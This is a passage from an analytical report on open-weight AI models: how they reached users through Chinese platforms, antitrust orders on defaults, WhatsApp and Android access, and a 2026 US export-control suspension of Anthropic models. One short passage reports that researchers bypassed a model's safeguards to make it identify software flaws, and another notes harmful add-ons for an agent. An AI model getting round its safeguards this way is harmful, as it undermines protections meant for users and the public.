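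Smaller models are good enough to summarise a letter or draft an appeal. They know less, make more mistakes on long tasks and need a separate search tool for current rules. The user also has to pick a model, replace it when it becomes outdated and do without a conversation history synced across devices. Few people are likely to go to this trouble for a service they can get free, though local use is hard to measure because the programs can work without contacting a server.

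One advantage of a PC over a phone is that its owner can usually give a program access to almost everything on it. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly in early 2026, runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through chat apps and can read files, send mail and operate other programs. It works with both open and closed models. Security researchers soon found harmful add-ons for it, so users who gained the access that Apple withholds on iPhones also faced some of the dangers Apple warns about.

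Independent companies can spare people the technical work of running open models. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched an assistant called Lumo in July 2025. It runs open models on Proton's own servers, and Proton says it keeps no record of conversations. Proton didn't need to train a model or ask OpenAI for permission. But it has to pay for computing while competing with free assistants from much richer companies. On an iPhone, Lumo also has no access to Mail, Messages or the side button.

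Privacy used to be the strongest reason to choose such a service, but Apple now makes a similar promise for Siri AI. It says that its servers don't store people's data or let anyone see it, and that outside experts can check this.

### Cost, first choice and leaving

Most people already used assistants for free, so the price test here is what free users get. Three days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT's free users would get o3-mini, a reasoning model. R1 didn't lead OpenAI to build o3-mini, but the timing suggests that it influenced the decision to offer it to free users. Cheap alternatives have not stopped OpenAI from earning money from free users through advertising. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and by May it was showing more than seven times as many as in March.

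Open weights have barely changed which AI assistant people outside China see first. Apple still decides what the iPhone's side button opens, and Meta kept control of the assistant button in WhatsApp when it stopped using open models. ChatGPT did gain a mass audience, but with a closed model, an early start and an open web that let anyone reach it. OpenAI is now an incumbent, with 1.2 billion weekly users.

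Leaving an assistant is easy when another one does the same job. After OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War, Americans deleted ChatGPT's app about three times as often as usual in the week of 9 March 2026, according to Huang. Many of them seem to have moved to Claude, another closed model, which had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from 1 to 5 March. Anthropic and Google both introduced tools that month for importing memories from other assistants.

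An open model gives people a stronger guarantee, since their conversations stay on their own disk and no company can change the model's behaviour, but it can't give them the access that Siri AI has. An iPhone owner can easily install another assistant, but it won't be able to search their messages or work their apps as Siri AI can. Switching to Android would help only partly, because Google's assistant has the fullest access on most Android phones.

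## DeepSeek inside Chinese incumbents' apps

Apple pays Google for the model behind Siri, but China's largest platforms got a strong model for free in early 2025. DeepSeek published the weights of R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone run, alter and sell the model without permission or payment. In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese business site 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had described the future he hoped for, in which DeepSeek would build the models and other companies would build products on them.

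### Six weeks in early 2025

R1 came out on 20 January. A week later, DeepSeek's app topped Apple's iPhone download charts, according to Bloomberg's *China’s DeepSeek Tops iPhone Downloads and Spurs AI Selloff* (2025). DeepSeek could not keep up with demand. Its app often showed a message that the server was busy, and in February the company stopped selling extra credit to developers for almost three weeks.

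Other companies could run the same model on their own chips. Honor added it to its phone assistant in early February, Mobile World Live reported, and Huawei, Oppo and Vivo did the same. On 13 February Tencent, the owner of WeChat, made the full version of R1 free to use in its chatbot, Yuanbao. Relatively few people had used Yuanbao until then. Lu's *Riding the DeepSeek wave* cites a third-quarter 2024 estimate of 1.18 million iPhone downloads for Yuanbao, against 71.68 million for Doubao, the chatbot of TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

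Three days later Tencent said it was testing R1 in the search function of Weixin, the Chinese version of WeChat. Baidu announced that it would also add DeepSeek's models to its search engine, the best known in China. Both companies kept their own models. Weixin's search still used Tencent's Hunyuan, according to the Taipei Times (2025), and people using Yuanbao could switch between Hunyuan and R1.

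Tencent could also give R1 material that DeepSeek's own app lacked. TechNode (2025) reported that Weixin's AI search drew on articles from accounts that publishers and companies run inside WeChat, but not on private chats. Outside search engines can't reach many of those articles.

Until 15 February, Doubao and Kimi, Moonshot's chatbot, had run two to three times as many advertisements as Yuanbao. Over the following week, Tencent promoted Yuanbao in nearly all its own products, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Yuanbao AI Assistant Outpaces ByteDance, MoonShot Rivals for Downloads*. It also bought the advertising positions Baidu sold next to searches for "deepseek", so people looking for DeepSeek could come across Tencent's app instead. When demand for R1 slowed WeChat's search, WeChat prompted people to download Yuanbao.

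TechNode (2025) reported that Tencent's Yuanbao reached second place among free apps in Apple's Chinese App Store on 22 February and passed DeepSeek to take first place on 3 March. It also cited an unconfirmed industry estimate that Tencent had spent 2.81 billion yuan, about 390 million dollars, on advertising in 27 days.

Download charts show which apps are gaining users but not how many people use them. *2025年中国AI类App流量分析报告* (李, 2025), a report for the research firm iResearch, estimates that Yuanbao grew from 0.9 million devices in January to 42.9 million in March, and DeepSeek from 18.9 million to 105.5 million. If the advertising estimate is right, Tencent paid roughly 9 dollars for each device it gained. Doubao also grew, from 48.2 million to 74.1 million, so the excitement about DeepSeek brought new people to chatbots in general. About 44 per cent of DeepSeek's users in February had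 no previous habit of using AI apps.

### Monthly users since then

QuestMobile, a Chinese firm that estimates app use, has published figures for the whole period. The figures in the table come from 天天值得买's *QuestMobile 2025全域AI应用市场报告* (2026), Chow's *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China's most popular AI app* (TechNode, 2026) and 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026).

| Month | DeepSeek, monthly users | Doubao, monthly users | Reported by |
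|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 193 million | 115 million | 天天值得买 |
| August 2025 | 143 million | 157 million | Chow |
| May 2026 | 130 million | 382 million | TechNode |
| September 2026 | 123 million | 419 million | 杨 |

DeepSeek lost more than a third of its users in eighteen months, while Doubao's user count more than tripled. QuestMobile's figures for March 2025 are much higher than iResearch's, but both show DeepSeek ahead of Doubao.

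By May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen app had also overtaken DeepSeek, with 167 million users. Yuanbao had fewer than any of these three. *AI App半年考* (杜 and 罗, 2026) cites another data firm, Xsignal, which combines app and web use and found that Yuanbao dropped below 100 million users in spring 2026. That was a few months after Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance spent billions of yuan promoting their chatbots over Lunar New Year.

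Like the worldwide figures, these counts are broken down by app. Nobody has published how many people get answers from DeepSeek's model inside WeChat, Baidu or a phone's assistant.

### Why Doubao pulled ahead

Because anyone could offer R1, DeepSeek could lose users to other apps that ran it, and some did leave for them. Among people who had mostly used DeepSeek in February 2025 and relied on it less in March, 李 found that 33.0 per cent turned to Yuanbao, which offered R1, and 46.6 per cent turned to Doubao, which runs on ByteDance's own models. Some used both. QuestMobile later found that almost 40 per cent of the people who left DeepSeek in May had switched to Doubao. Keeping R1's weights private would probably not have kept the users who switched to Doubao.

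ByteDance could reach users through Douyin, its Chinese version of TikTok, which had 1.029 billion monthly users in the first half of 2026. But Tencent's WeChat had 1.154 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *QuestMobile发布AI原生APP用户规模榜* (2026), and Tencent had been advertising DeepSeek, the most talked-about model in the country. Still, the average user of Tencent's Yuanbao opened it 38.7 times in September 2026, compared with 72.0 for ByteDance's Doubao.

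Alibaba's experience over the New Year holiday was similar. Money and a huge audience raised Qwen's monthly users from 72 million in January 2026 to 322 million in February, but the number fell back to between 170 and 190 million once the promotion ended.

Doubao gave people more reasons to come back. In May 2025 it added live video calls, so someone could point their phone at a broken tap and ask what to do. Li Bangzhu, whose site Aicpb.com tracks the popularity of AI products, told Chow that ByteDance constantly considers which practical problems to solve, rather than just adding model capabilities. DeepSeek's app remained mostly a text chat through 2025, with no voice calls or image generation. This fits Liang's plan to leave products to others.

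DeepSeek also had trouble serving its existing users. Among people who used AI apps on at least ten days a month, 李 found that the share who opened DeepSeek on fewer than half of those days rose from 24.0 to 34.1 per cent between February and March 2025, while the equivalent share for Doubao fell from 22.5 to 16.5 per cent. 李 noted that DeepSeek's app slowed when many people used it at once, and attributed Yuanbao's success partly to Tencent's ample computing power.

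DeepSeek's remaining users spent an average of 136.7 minutes in the app in September 2026, slightly more than Doubao's users, according to 每日经济新闻's *AI入口大战接近尾声？* (2026). That was 9.5 per cent more than in June, while Doubao's average fell by 7.8 per cent. DeepSeek seems to have lost mainly casual users, which would raise its average by itself. Doubao has more than three times as many users, so people still spend about 3.3 times as many minutes on it in total.

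DeepSeek's neglect of consumer features and its shortage of computing power explain its losses better than the platforms' advertising does. How much Douyin contributed to Doubao's lead is harder to say, because ByteDance had both a better product for casual users and a billion people to show it to. Kimi offers a partial comparison, since its developer, Moonshot, has no large app of its own to promote it. 杜 and 罗 (2026) reported in *AI App月报* that Kimi's monthly users rose by 62 per cent in July 2026, when Moonshot released K3, but only to 42 million. A much-discussed model can attract users without a platform behind it, though not on Doubao's scale.

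### Baidu changes its mind

Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, argued throughout 2024 that closed models would stay ahead of open ones, and Baidu charged 59.9 yuan (about 8 dollars) a month for the best version of its chatbot, Ernie Bot. In February 2025 Baidu announced that Ernie Bot would be free from 1 April, which observers saw as a response to DeepSeek, according to Caixin's *Tencent, Baidu Look to Capitalize on DeepSeek’s Stunning Rise* (2025). A day later Baidu promised to publish its next model, Ernie 4.5, and it released the weights on 30 June.

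DeepSeek very probably caused this. Alibaba had been publishing strong Qwen models since 2023 without changing Li's mind, and that February he told investors DeepSeek had shown how much open release helps a model spread. But Baidu also had little market share left to protect. By iResearch's count, Baidu's chatbot app was on 8.4 million devices in January 2025, before most people had heard of R1, while Doubao was on 48.2 million.

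The change was also incomplete, since Baidu kept its stronger Ernie 5.0 closed when it presented the model that November. Publishing Ernie 4.5 doesn't seem to have helped Baidu's chatbot. The average user opened the Ernie app fewer than 20 times in September 2026.

ByteDance, which had the most popular chatbot, felt less pressure to open its models. It released a mid-sized open model in August 2025 but kept the main models behind Doubao closed. Alibaba has continued to release open models, including Qwen 3.8-Max in the summer of 2026, DW (2026) reported. The companies that opened their models were mostly those that were behind or, like Alibaba with its cloud business, had something else to sell.

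### Who gained

Users got better terms for a while. They could use R1 free in Yuanbao when DeepSeek's own app was overloaded, and Baidu dropped its subscription. Doubao and Qwen have since added paid versions. Nearly every seller in China also raised its API prices in April 2026, according to iResearch's *2026年4月中国头部AI用户行为月报* (2026), but DeepSeek cut its prices. Developers therefore still had a cheap alternative, which is consistent with DeepSeek's large share of their traffic elsewhere.

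Tencent paid for chips and advertising but owed DeepSeek nothing for R1. Lu describes the Yuanbao campaign as also giving Tencent time to improve its own model, Hunyuan, and it didn't need much. Fortune (2025) reported that Tencent released its own reasoning model for Yuanbao within days of adding R1, and that by the end of February it was preparing to test another, Turbo S, in the app.

DeepSeek broke into a market that much larger companies controlled, and 123 million people still open its app each month. They came for a free app with an excellent model, which DeepSeek could have offered while keeping the weights private, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Opening the weights also let other companies build the model into their own apps, but those companies still decide where the AI features appear and which model runs them.

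The phone makers have the widest reach. Their AI features had 783 million monthly users in September 2026, including people who only received automatic suggestions. QuestMobile credited open models with helping them compete in 2025, but their assistants were already on the phones. The phone makers also run the app stores on Chinese Android phones, which come without Google's. In June 2026 they reached an agreement with WeChat, the main messaging app, that lets their assistants pass it some requests.

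Someone tired of DeepSeek's busy servers in February 2025 could use R1 in another app the same day, but had to leave their old conversations behind. Leaving WeChat would have been far harder because their contacts were there. Tencent could leave most easily, since it could stop using R1 whenever its own Hunyuan model was good enough.

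## Legal orders that opened distribution channels

Courts and regulators have sometimes forced firms that control a distribution channel to open it to competitors. They have made Microsoft and Google offer menus of competing products, limited Google's deals to be the default, and ordered Meta to let rival assistants back into WhatsApp. Open products gain from such orders only if people choose something different, which depends on why they kept the default.

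### Why people stay with Google

Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches. It attributes this share to the quality of its results, while antitrust authorities point to the contracts that make it the default. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested both explanations in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a field experiment with 2,354 American desktop users. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and at the start 96 per cent used Google for most searches. The researchers left a control group alone, and its habits did not change. They divided the other participants into three groups.

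| Group | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked which search engine people wanted as their default and helped them set it | 1.2% chose Microsoft's Bing |
| Switch bonus | Paid people to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to choose again | 58% switched for $10, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Default change | Paid people $10 to make Bing the default for two days, then gave no further instructions | 81% accepted, and Bing still had a 46% share among them after two months |

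The active-choice result is evidence against the idea that people stay with Google because switching is a nuisance. Almost nobody left when the researchers removed that nuisance. Two weeks of using Bing had a much larger effect. Google's users had rarely tried Bing and had underestimated it. Of those who chose to keep it after the two weeks, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected and 57 per cent said they had got used to it.

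Inattention explains part of the default-change result. Among people who still had Bing at the end, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or been too lazy to do so, and 38 per cent said they preferred it. Allcott and colleagues estimated from a statistical model that 34 per cent of users persistently pay no attention to which search engine they have, and that the effort of switching hardly matters.

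Many people also have a real preference for Google. Paying people $1 raised Bing's share to 31 per cent for two weeks, but paying them $25 raised it only to 74 per cent. The quality of individual results had less influence than expected. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, people noticed the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, which could have been chance.

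Allcott and colleagues then used the model to simulate possible regulations. Removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs together would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 per cent. A choice screen that makes people pick a search engine from a menu when they first install Chrome would add only 1.3 points. Making Bing the default in every browser would add 39 points, but it would leave many people stuck with a search engine they disliked, and the average loss to users would be equivalent to $73 each per year.

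The experiment covered desktop browsers, so it can't show how hard it is for people to change the search bar on a phone. The participants were also better educated than the average American. Microsoft supplied data for the study, three of its authors had worked at Microsoft Research, and another had consulted for Google in litigation.

### Choice screens

The first large choice screen came from a complaint by the Norwegian browser maker Opera. In December 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would offer Windows users a menu of browsers for five years. From March 2010 the menu appeared on European PCs that had Internet Explorer as the default. It listed twelve browsers, showing the five most popular first in random order. The Commission counted 84 million browser downloads through the menu by November 2010.

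Browser shares shifted that year, mostly towards Chrome. In Europe, Chrome rose from 5.06 per cent in December 2009 to 14.58 per cent a year later, according to StatCounter, while Firefox stayed at about 38 per cent. But Chrome gained almost as much worldwide, and most people outside Europe never saw the menu, so the menu probably sped up the change a little without causing it.

A mistake by Microsoft gives better evidence of the menu's effect. A Windows 7 update left the menu out on about 15 million PCs from May 2011 to July 2012. Mozilla said that daily Firefox downloads fell by 63 per cent to about 20,000, then recovered to about 50,000 once the menu returned. It estimated that it lost 6 to 9 million downloads in total. Mozilla had an interest in a high estimate, and some people who download a browser soon abandon it, but it is hard to explain otherwise why downloads fell when the menu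 disappeared and recovered when it returned. The Commission fined Microsoft 561 million euros in 2013 for breaking its promise.

Google's menu of search engines on Android phones, which followed the Commission's 2018 decision, had a weaker design. From March 2020 it appeared when someone set up a new phone in Europe. Google took one of the four places and auctioned the other three in each country, with a winner paying only when a user selected it. The economist Michael Ostrovsky showed that this rule favoured search engines that earned more per user over more popular ones. For example, a search engine that earns 10 euros from each user can outbid one that earns 5 euros, even if only one person in a hundred would pick the first and five in a hundred would pick the second.

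DuckDuckGo, which earns less from each user because it doesn't track people, complained that the auction had priced it out of most countries. Google dropped the auction in September 2021 and made the menu longer and free to join. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, cited by Allcott and colleagues, found that the European menu had only a small effect on search shares.

Russia's experience was different. After a 2017 settlement with the country's competition authority, Google offered a choice of search engine on existing phones as well as new ones. The share of Android searches that went to Yandex, the main Russian search engine, rose from under 40 per cent to more than half by the end of 2019. Most Russians already knew Yandex from their PCs and didn't have to guess at its quality, an advantage that a menu can't give an unfamiliar search engine.

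Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA), which imposes duties on very large platforms, has also brought browser menus to phones. Apple's appeared when people in the EU first opened Safari. Within days, Brave reported that its daily installations on European iPhones had risen from about 8,000 to 11,000. Mozilla later said that daily Firefox users on iPhones had roughly doubled in Germany and France.

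Apple redesigned the menu after regulators and competitors criticised the first version, and the Commission closed its investigation in April 2025. But these gains started from a very low level, and Firefox still has less than 1 per cent of phone traffic worldwide. People who picked Firefox on an iPhone in 2024 still got a browser built on Apple's WebKit, because Mozilla had not released an iPhone version with its own engine.

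### Limits on Google's default deals

In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully protected its search monopoly by paying browser makers, phone makers and mobile networks for exclusive default positions. Google was spending about $26 billion a year on defaults. The US government asked him to order the sale of Chrome, ban the payments and require choice screens, among other things. Mehta rejected these three requests as too severe or too weakly supported by the evidence in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

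Google may still pay to be the default, but the company it pays must be free to change the default every year and to choose a different one for, say, private browsing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of some data from its web index, along with data on how people use its search engine. For five years it must also supply them with search results and text advertisements. A competitor can use Google's results for at most 40 per cent of its queries in the first year and for a smaller share each year after that, so it has to develop its own.

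Mehta extended these remedies to generative AI because chatbots that search the web do much the same job as search engines, and because Google might use the "same anticompetitive playbook" to promote Gemini. Google therefore can't require phone makers to install Gemini in return for access to the Play Store, or pay them to exclude other assistants.

The duty to supply search results could matter more to open-weight models than the limits on defaults, because an independent assistant built on open weights needs a source of current web pages. The assistant's owner can qualify for the results by meeting data-security standards, posing no risk to US national security and showing a plan to compete in or with the search market. Those conditions may exclude DeepSeek's own app, but probably not an American company that runs DeepSeek's weights.

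Shared data on users' behaviour may be less valuable. Allcott and colleagues estimated from Bing's records that Google's data would raise the click-through rate on Bing's results from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent, too little to win many users. They consider this their most speculative finding, and the estimate doesn't cover the index or the ready-made search results.

The payments remain the most disputed part of the case. Mehta accepted that banning them could stimulate competition, and that companies have a reason to stay with Google while it can pay more than its rivals. But he feared the effect on companies that depend on the money. Mozilla is the clearest example, because it gets most of its income from Google. A ban was the remedy most likely to open the default position to rivals, but it might have ruined Firefox, the best-known open-source browser.

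The government has asked the appeals court to order the ban, arguing that Mehta wrongly put such side effects ahead of restoring competition. It did not appeal the refusal to make Google sell Chrome. Google wants the court to overturn the whole judgment, as PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* reported. The court had not scheduled the hearing by late October 2026, but the American Economic Liberties Project's *Gemini’s Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* (2026) gives an expected date of early 2027.

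The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for tougher remedies, also points out that the limits on contracts took effect in February 2026 and that Google's share of US searches had not visibly fallen by August. Half a year is a short time to judge limits on deals that companies can reconsider once a year. Data sharing depends on a technical committee that was still settling legal protection for its staff that August, according to a filing published by the U.S. Department of Justice.

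### Epic and the Play Store

Epic Games sued Google in August 2020 over the Play Store's rules and its 30 per cent commission. In December 2023 a jury in San Francisco found that Google had an illegal monopoly over Android app distribution and billing. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to stop requiring developers to use its payment system and to stop paying companies not to launch rival stores.

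Donato also tried to solve the shortage of apps that had weakened Amazon's store. A store with few apps attracts few customers, which gives developers little reason to support it. His order required Google to carry rival stores inside the Play Store for three years and let them offer Google's own catalogue of apps, unless a developer objected.

An appeals court upheld the verdict and the order in July 2025, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend the order that October. A month later Epic and Google proposed a settlement. Google would let people install registered rival stores from the web after a single, neutrally worded screen, instead of carrying those stores itself. Donato, who had to approve the change to the American order, questioned whether it served anyone besides the two companies. In March 2026 Google announced a worldwide version, with a standard commission of 20 per cent on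 in-app purchases and a separate charge for developers who use its payment system.

Litigation lowered a commission that had stayed largely unchanged despite Android's open code and the freedom to install other stores. The ruling may also influence the search case, since the Justice Department relies on it heavily in its appeal. The registered-store programme should help established companies such as Epic more than small open-source stores such as F-Droid, which still face Google's new developer registration rules.

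### WhatsApp shuts out rival assistants

Companies exchange messages with WhatsApp users through the WhatsApp for Business API, which Meta opened to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. AI companies used it to offer chatbots that people could message like any other contact. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) reports, using dates from the Commission's decision, that the assistant Luzia joined in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, they could reply to users for free.

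On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to bar general-purpose assistants. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to existing ones, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed. According to PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly*, Meta said the chatbots had increased message volume and needed a kind of support it wasn't ready to give. OpenAI told its WhatsApp users to move to the ChatGPT app. WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* reported that more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp by then.

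Italy's competition authority acted first, in December. In response, Meta let rivals stay on WhatsApp in Italy but blocked them elsewhere, and on 12 January Brazil's authority ordered it to suspend the new terms there too, according to TLT's *AI chatbots and competition law*. The European Commission had also opened an investigation in December.

On 4 March 2026 Meta offered to readmit the assistants in Europe for a fee of 4.9 to 13.23 euro cents a message, depending on the user's country. eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe* reported that a spokesperson argued this removed the need for immediate intervention.

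Suppose the driver with the parking fine asks an assistant on WhatsApp how to appeal, and it replies in three messages. Meta's fee would have been between 15 and 40 euro cents. By comparison, the law firm's contract summary cost less than 2 US cents with GPT-5, before any reasoning text. The provider of an assistant built on a free open model would therefore have paid Meta many times what it spent on producing the answer, so using free weights would have done little to reduce its total cost.

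### The Commission's order and Meta's objection

On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the free access to WhatsApp that had existed before October. According to *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta appeared to dominate consumer messaging in Europe, the ban appeared to abuse that position, and the fee in practice had the same effect as the ban. The Commission also thought that waiting for a final decision could do irreparable harm, because small companies might have left the market by then. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the market "could have tipped" towards one company.

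These findings are provisional. The order lasts until the investigation ends or, at the latest, until June 2029. The Commission had last used this power in 2019.

The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reported that the Commission rejected three of Meta's arguments: that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The first argument raised the main legal question. Since a 1998 judgment known as *Bronner*, European law has generally required a dominant company to share something it built for itself only if competitors can't do without it. It would be hard to argue that ChatGPT, which has its own app and more than a billion users, can't do without WhatsApp.

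The Commission avoided that test by relying on a 2025 ruling about Google's Android Auto software for cars, in which the EU's top court decided that the test does not apply to a platform a company developed for others to use. Meta had built the business interface for other companies and had admitted AI assistants to it for more than two years, so the Commission did not have to show that WhatsApp was indispensable. Schrepel found no other Commission decision that used the Android Auto ruling in this way.

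Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other huge companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This objection has become stronger since 1 October, when Meta again began charging businesses for each reply they send to customers, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). AI companies in the EU pay nothing.

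Still, a fee that no rival can afford would in effect let Meta restore the ban. The Commission could have looked for a price between zero and such a fee. Schrepel notes that no earlier Commission order of this kind set the price at zero, and that the decision leaves open what Meta could lawfully charge. The decision could also discourage other companies from opening their platforms if they expect to be unable to close them again.

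Meta still bars rival assistants from WhatsApp except where a law or regulator requires it to admit them. It admits them free in the European Economic Area and, since 15 October 2026, in Türkiye, but charges them in Brazil. It is unclear how many people have gone back to using them there. OpenAI had spent months moving its users to its own app, which doesn't depend on Meta, so the order probably matters more to small companies like Luzia, which are less likely to get people to install another app.

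### Assistants on Android phones

Android matters more broadly than WhatsApp because it controls what an assistant can do across a whole phone. In Europe, the Digital Markets Act requires Google to give competitors the same access to Android's functions as its own services have. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission set out what this means for AI assistants in a decision covering 11 functions. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes these functions.

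People will be able to open a rival assistant by holding down the home button or saying its name, even with the screen off. With their permission, it will be able to read the screen, use data that other apps choose to share and carry out tasks in those apps. Gemini can already operate an app in a hidden window, for example to order food while the user does something else, and Google will have to let rivals do the same. Google must provide this access for free, including to assistants that are not the phone's default.

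Open-weight models benefit most directly from the rules on running models on the phone itself. Companies other than Google will be able to install their own models, run them under the same conditions as Google's and let other apps use them. One company could adapt a small open model and supply it to dozens of apps on a phone, without any of them paying Google or sending data to a server.

Google must make most of the changes by 1 August 2027, when the next major version of Android is due. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their names at once. A second decision, announced in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), requires Google to share search data from January 2027. Providers of chatbots that search the web can apply for the data.

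*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, judged the Commission's April draft to be well targeted. The final version gave Google more control by letting it restrict five of the most powerful functions, including operating other apps, to assistants certified for privacy and security. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) criticises this change for returning some of the discretion that the draft had taken from Google.

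Some restriction is reasonable for the same security reasons that apply to assistants on iPhones. Independent third parties will take part in certification, the criteria must be objective, and each assessment may take no more than four weeks. But a volunteer project may find the process harder than OpenAI would. The final terms are due by 1 May 2027, so nobody yet knows how demanding they will be.

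Google's parent company, Alphabet, challenged the Android decision in the EU's General Court on 28 September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission opened specification proceeding to assist Google to comply with interoperability*. Phone makers can still choose the default assistant and sell that position, so Google can keep paying Samsung to promote Gemini in Europe even after rivals get equal access to the Android functions.

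### Which orders moved users

Of these orders, only Russia's search screen clearly moved a large share of a market. The browser menus moved some people, including a modest number to Firefox. Europe's first Android search screen moved very few, and the American search remedies have not yet had a visible effect. The WhatsApp order restored an option that Meta had taken away, and the Android decision will create new options in 2027. Epic's case mainly improved prices for developers.

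A menu works best for products people already know, which puts most open ones at a disadvantage. Chrome gained far more than Firefox while Microsoft's menu was in use, and a menu of assistants would probably favour ChatGPT over anything built on open weights. Allcott and colleagues simulated an alternative in which every browser starts with Bing and shows a menu only after people have had time to try it. In the simulation, Google's share fell by 15 percentage points and users were no worse off overall. But regulators would have to choose which product people try first, and would face disputes over every candidate. With assistants, they would also be choosing whose answers millions of people see first.

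Once Google shares the required Android functions, people who have already chosen an open assistant will be able to use it for jobs that only Gemini can do now. This benefit doesn't depend on users picking a rival from a menu. It mainly makes leaving easier for the minority who want to, and it removes a good reason for others not to try an open assistant. Even a well-designed order takes time, though. The Commission opened the Android proceedings in January 2026, and people will wait until the summer of 2027 for the first results, while the companies that own the defaults keep adding users.

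## Access cut-offs, computing power and the open-weights dispute of 2026

Governments can close distribution channels as well as open them. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which limit what technology may go to foreigners, to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. No one could have seen this power in market shares beforehand, because it doesn't depend on how many people use a model.

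### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government's order reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered every foreign national, including Anthropic's employees. It also applied to foreigners in the United States, because US law treats giving them access to controlled technology as an export to their home country, as Steptoe's *The AI in your practice can vanish by government order* explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

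Fable 5 was on general release with strong safeguards, and Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use it. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that used it to find security flaws. *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, had received access to Mythos in this way.

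The government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same task, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious reason to play down the problem, but if its tests were right, the order withdrew an ability that anyone could still get by downloading Kimi K2.7.

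On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Most customers had an easy substitute because Anthropic's older models stayed available, and it is unclear how many went elsewhere. Investors expected open models to gain, and shares in Z.ai, which had just released its open GLM-5.2, rose by more than 30 per cent on the Monday after the order. But the four most used models on OpenRouter were already Chinese that week, and open models' share of Vercel's traffic kept rising after Fable 5 came back. Price explains the trend at least as well as the order does, since DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens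 and Fable 5 $50.

Organisations that had relied on Mythos had fewer alternatives. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI for its cyber defences, which would have replaced one American supplier with another.

### Britain's dependence

The British government asked Washington for an exemption. White House officials signalled that there was "zero chance" of one, according to *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026). By August Britain was assessing how losing access to the leading models would affect its consumers and businesses, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), which cited the *Financial Times*. The June order had raised fears that even a short delay could reduce productivity and leave British companies more exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks. The government pointed to a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware and a £500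 million fund for domestic AI.

Britain's official testers also depend on the cooperation of American companies. The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release, but Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model in September.

The owner of a closed model can also make it worse without switching it off. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade answers for people who seemed to be using its model to train competing systems. He writes that Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

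### Weights already on a disk

An order like the one in June could not have stopped people from using a model they had already downloaded. The US government could have told American hosts to stop serving foreigners, but a copy on a company's own server in Leeds would have kept working, much as Huawei kept Android's open code after losing Google's services. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues more generally in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026) that the power to revoke a model comes from the API contract, so it applies only to the developer's customers.

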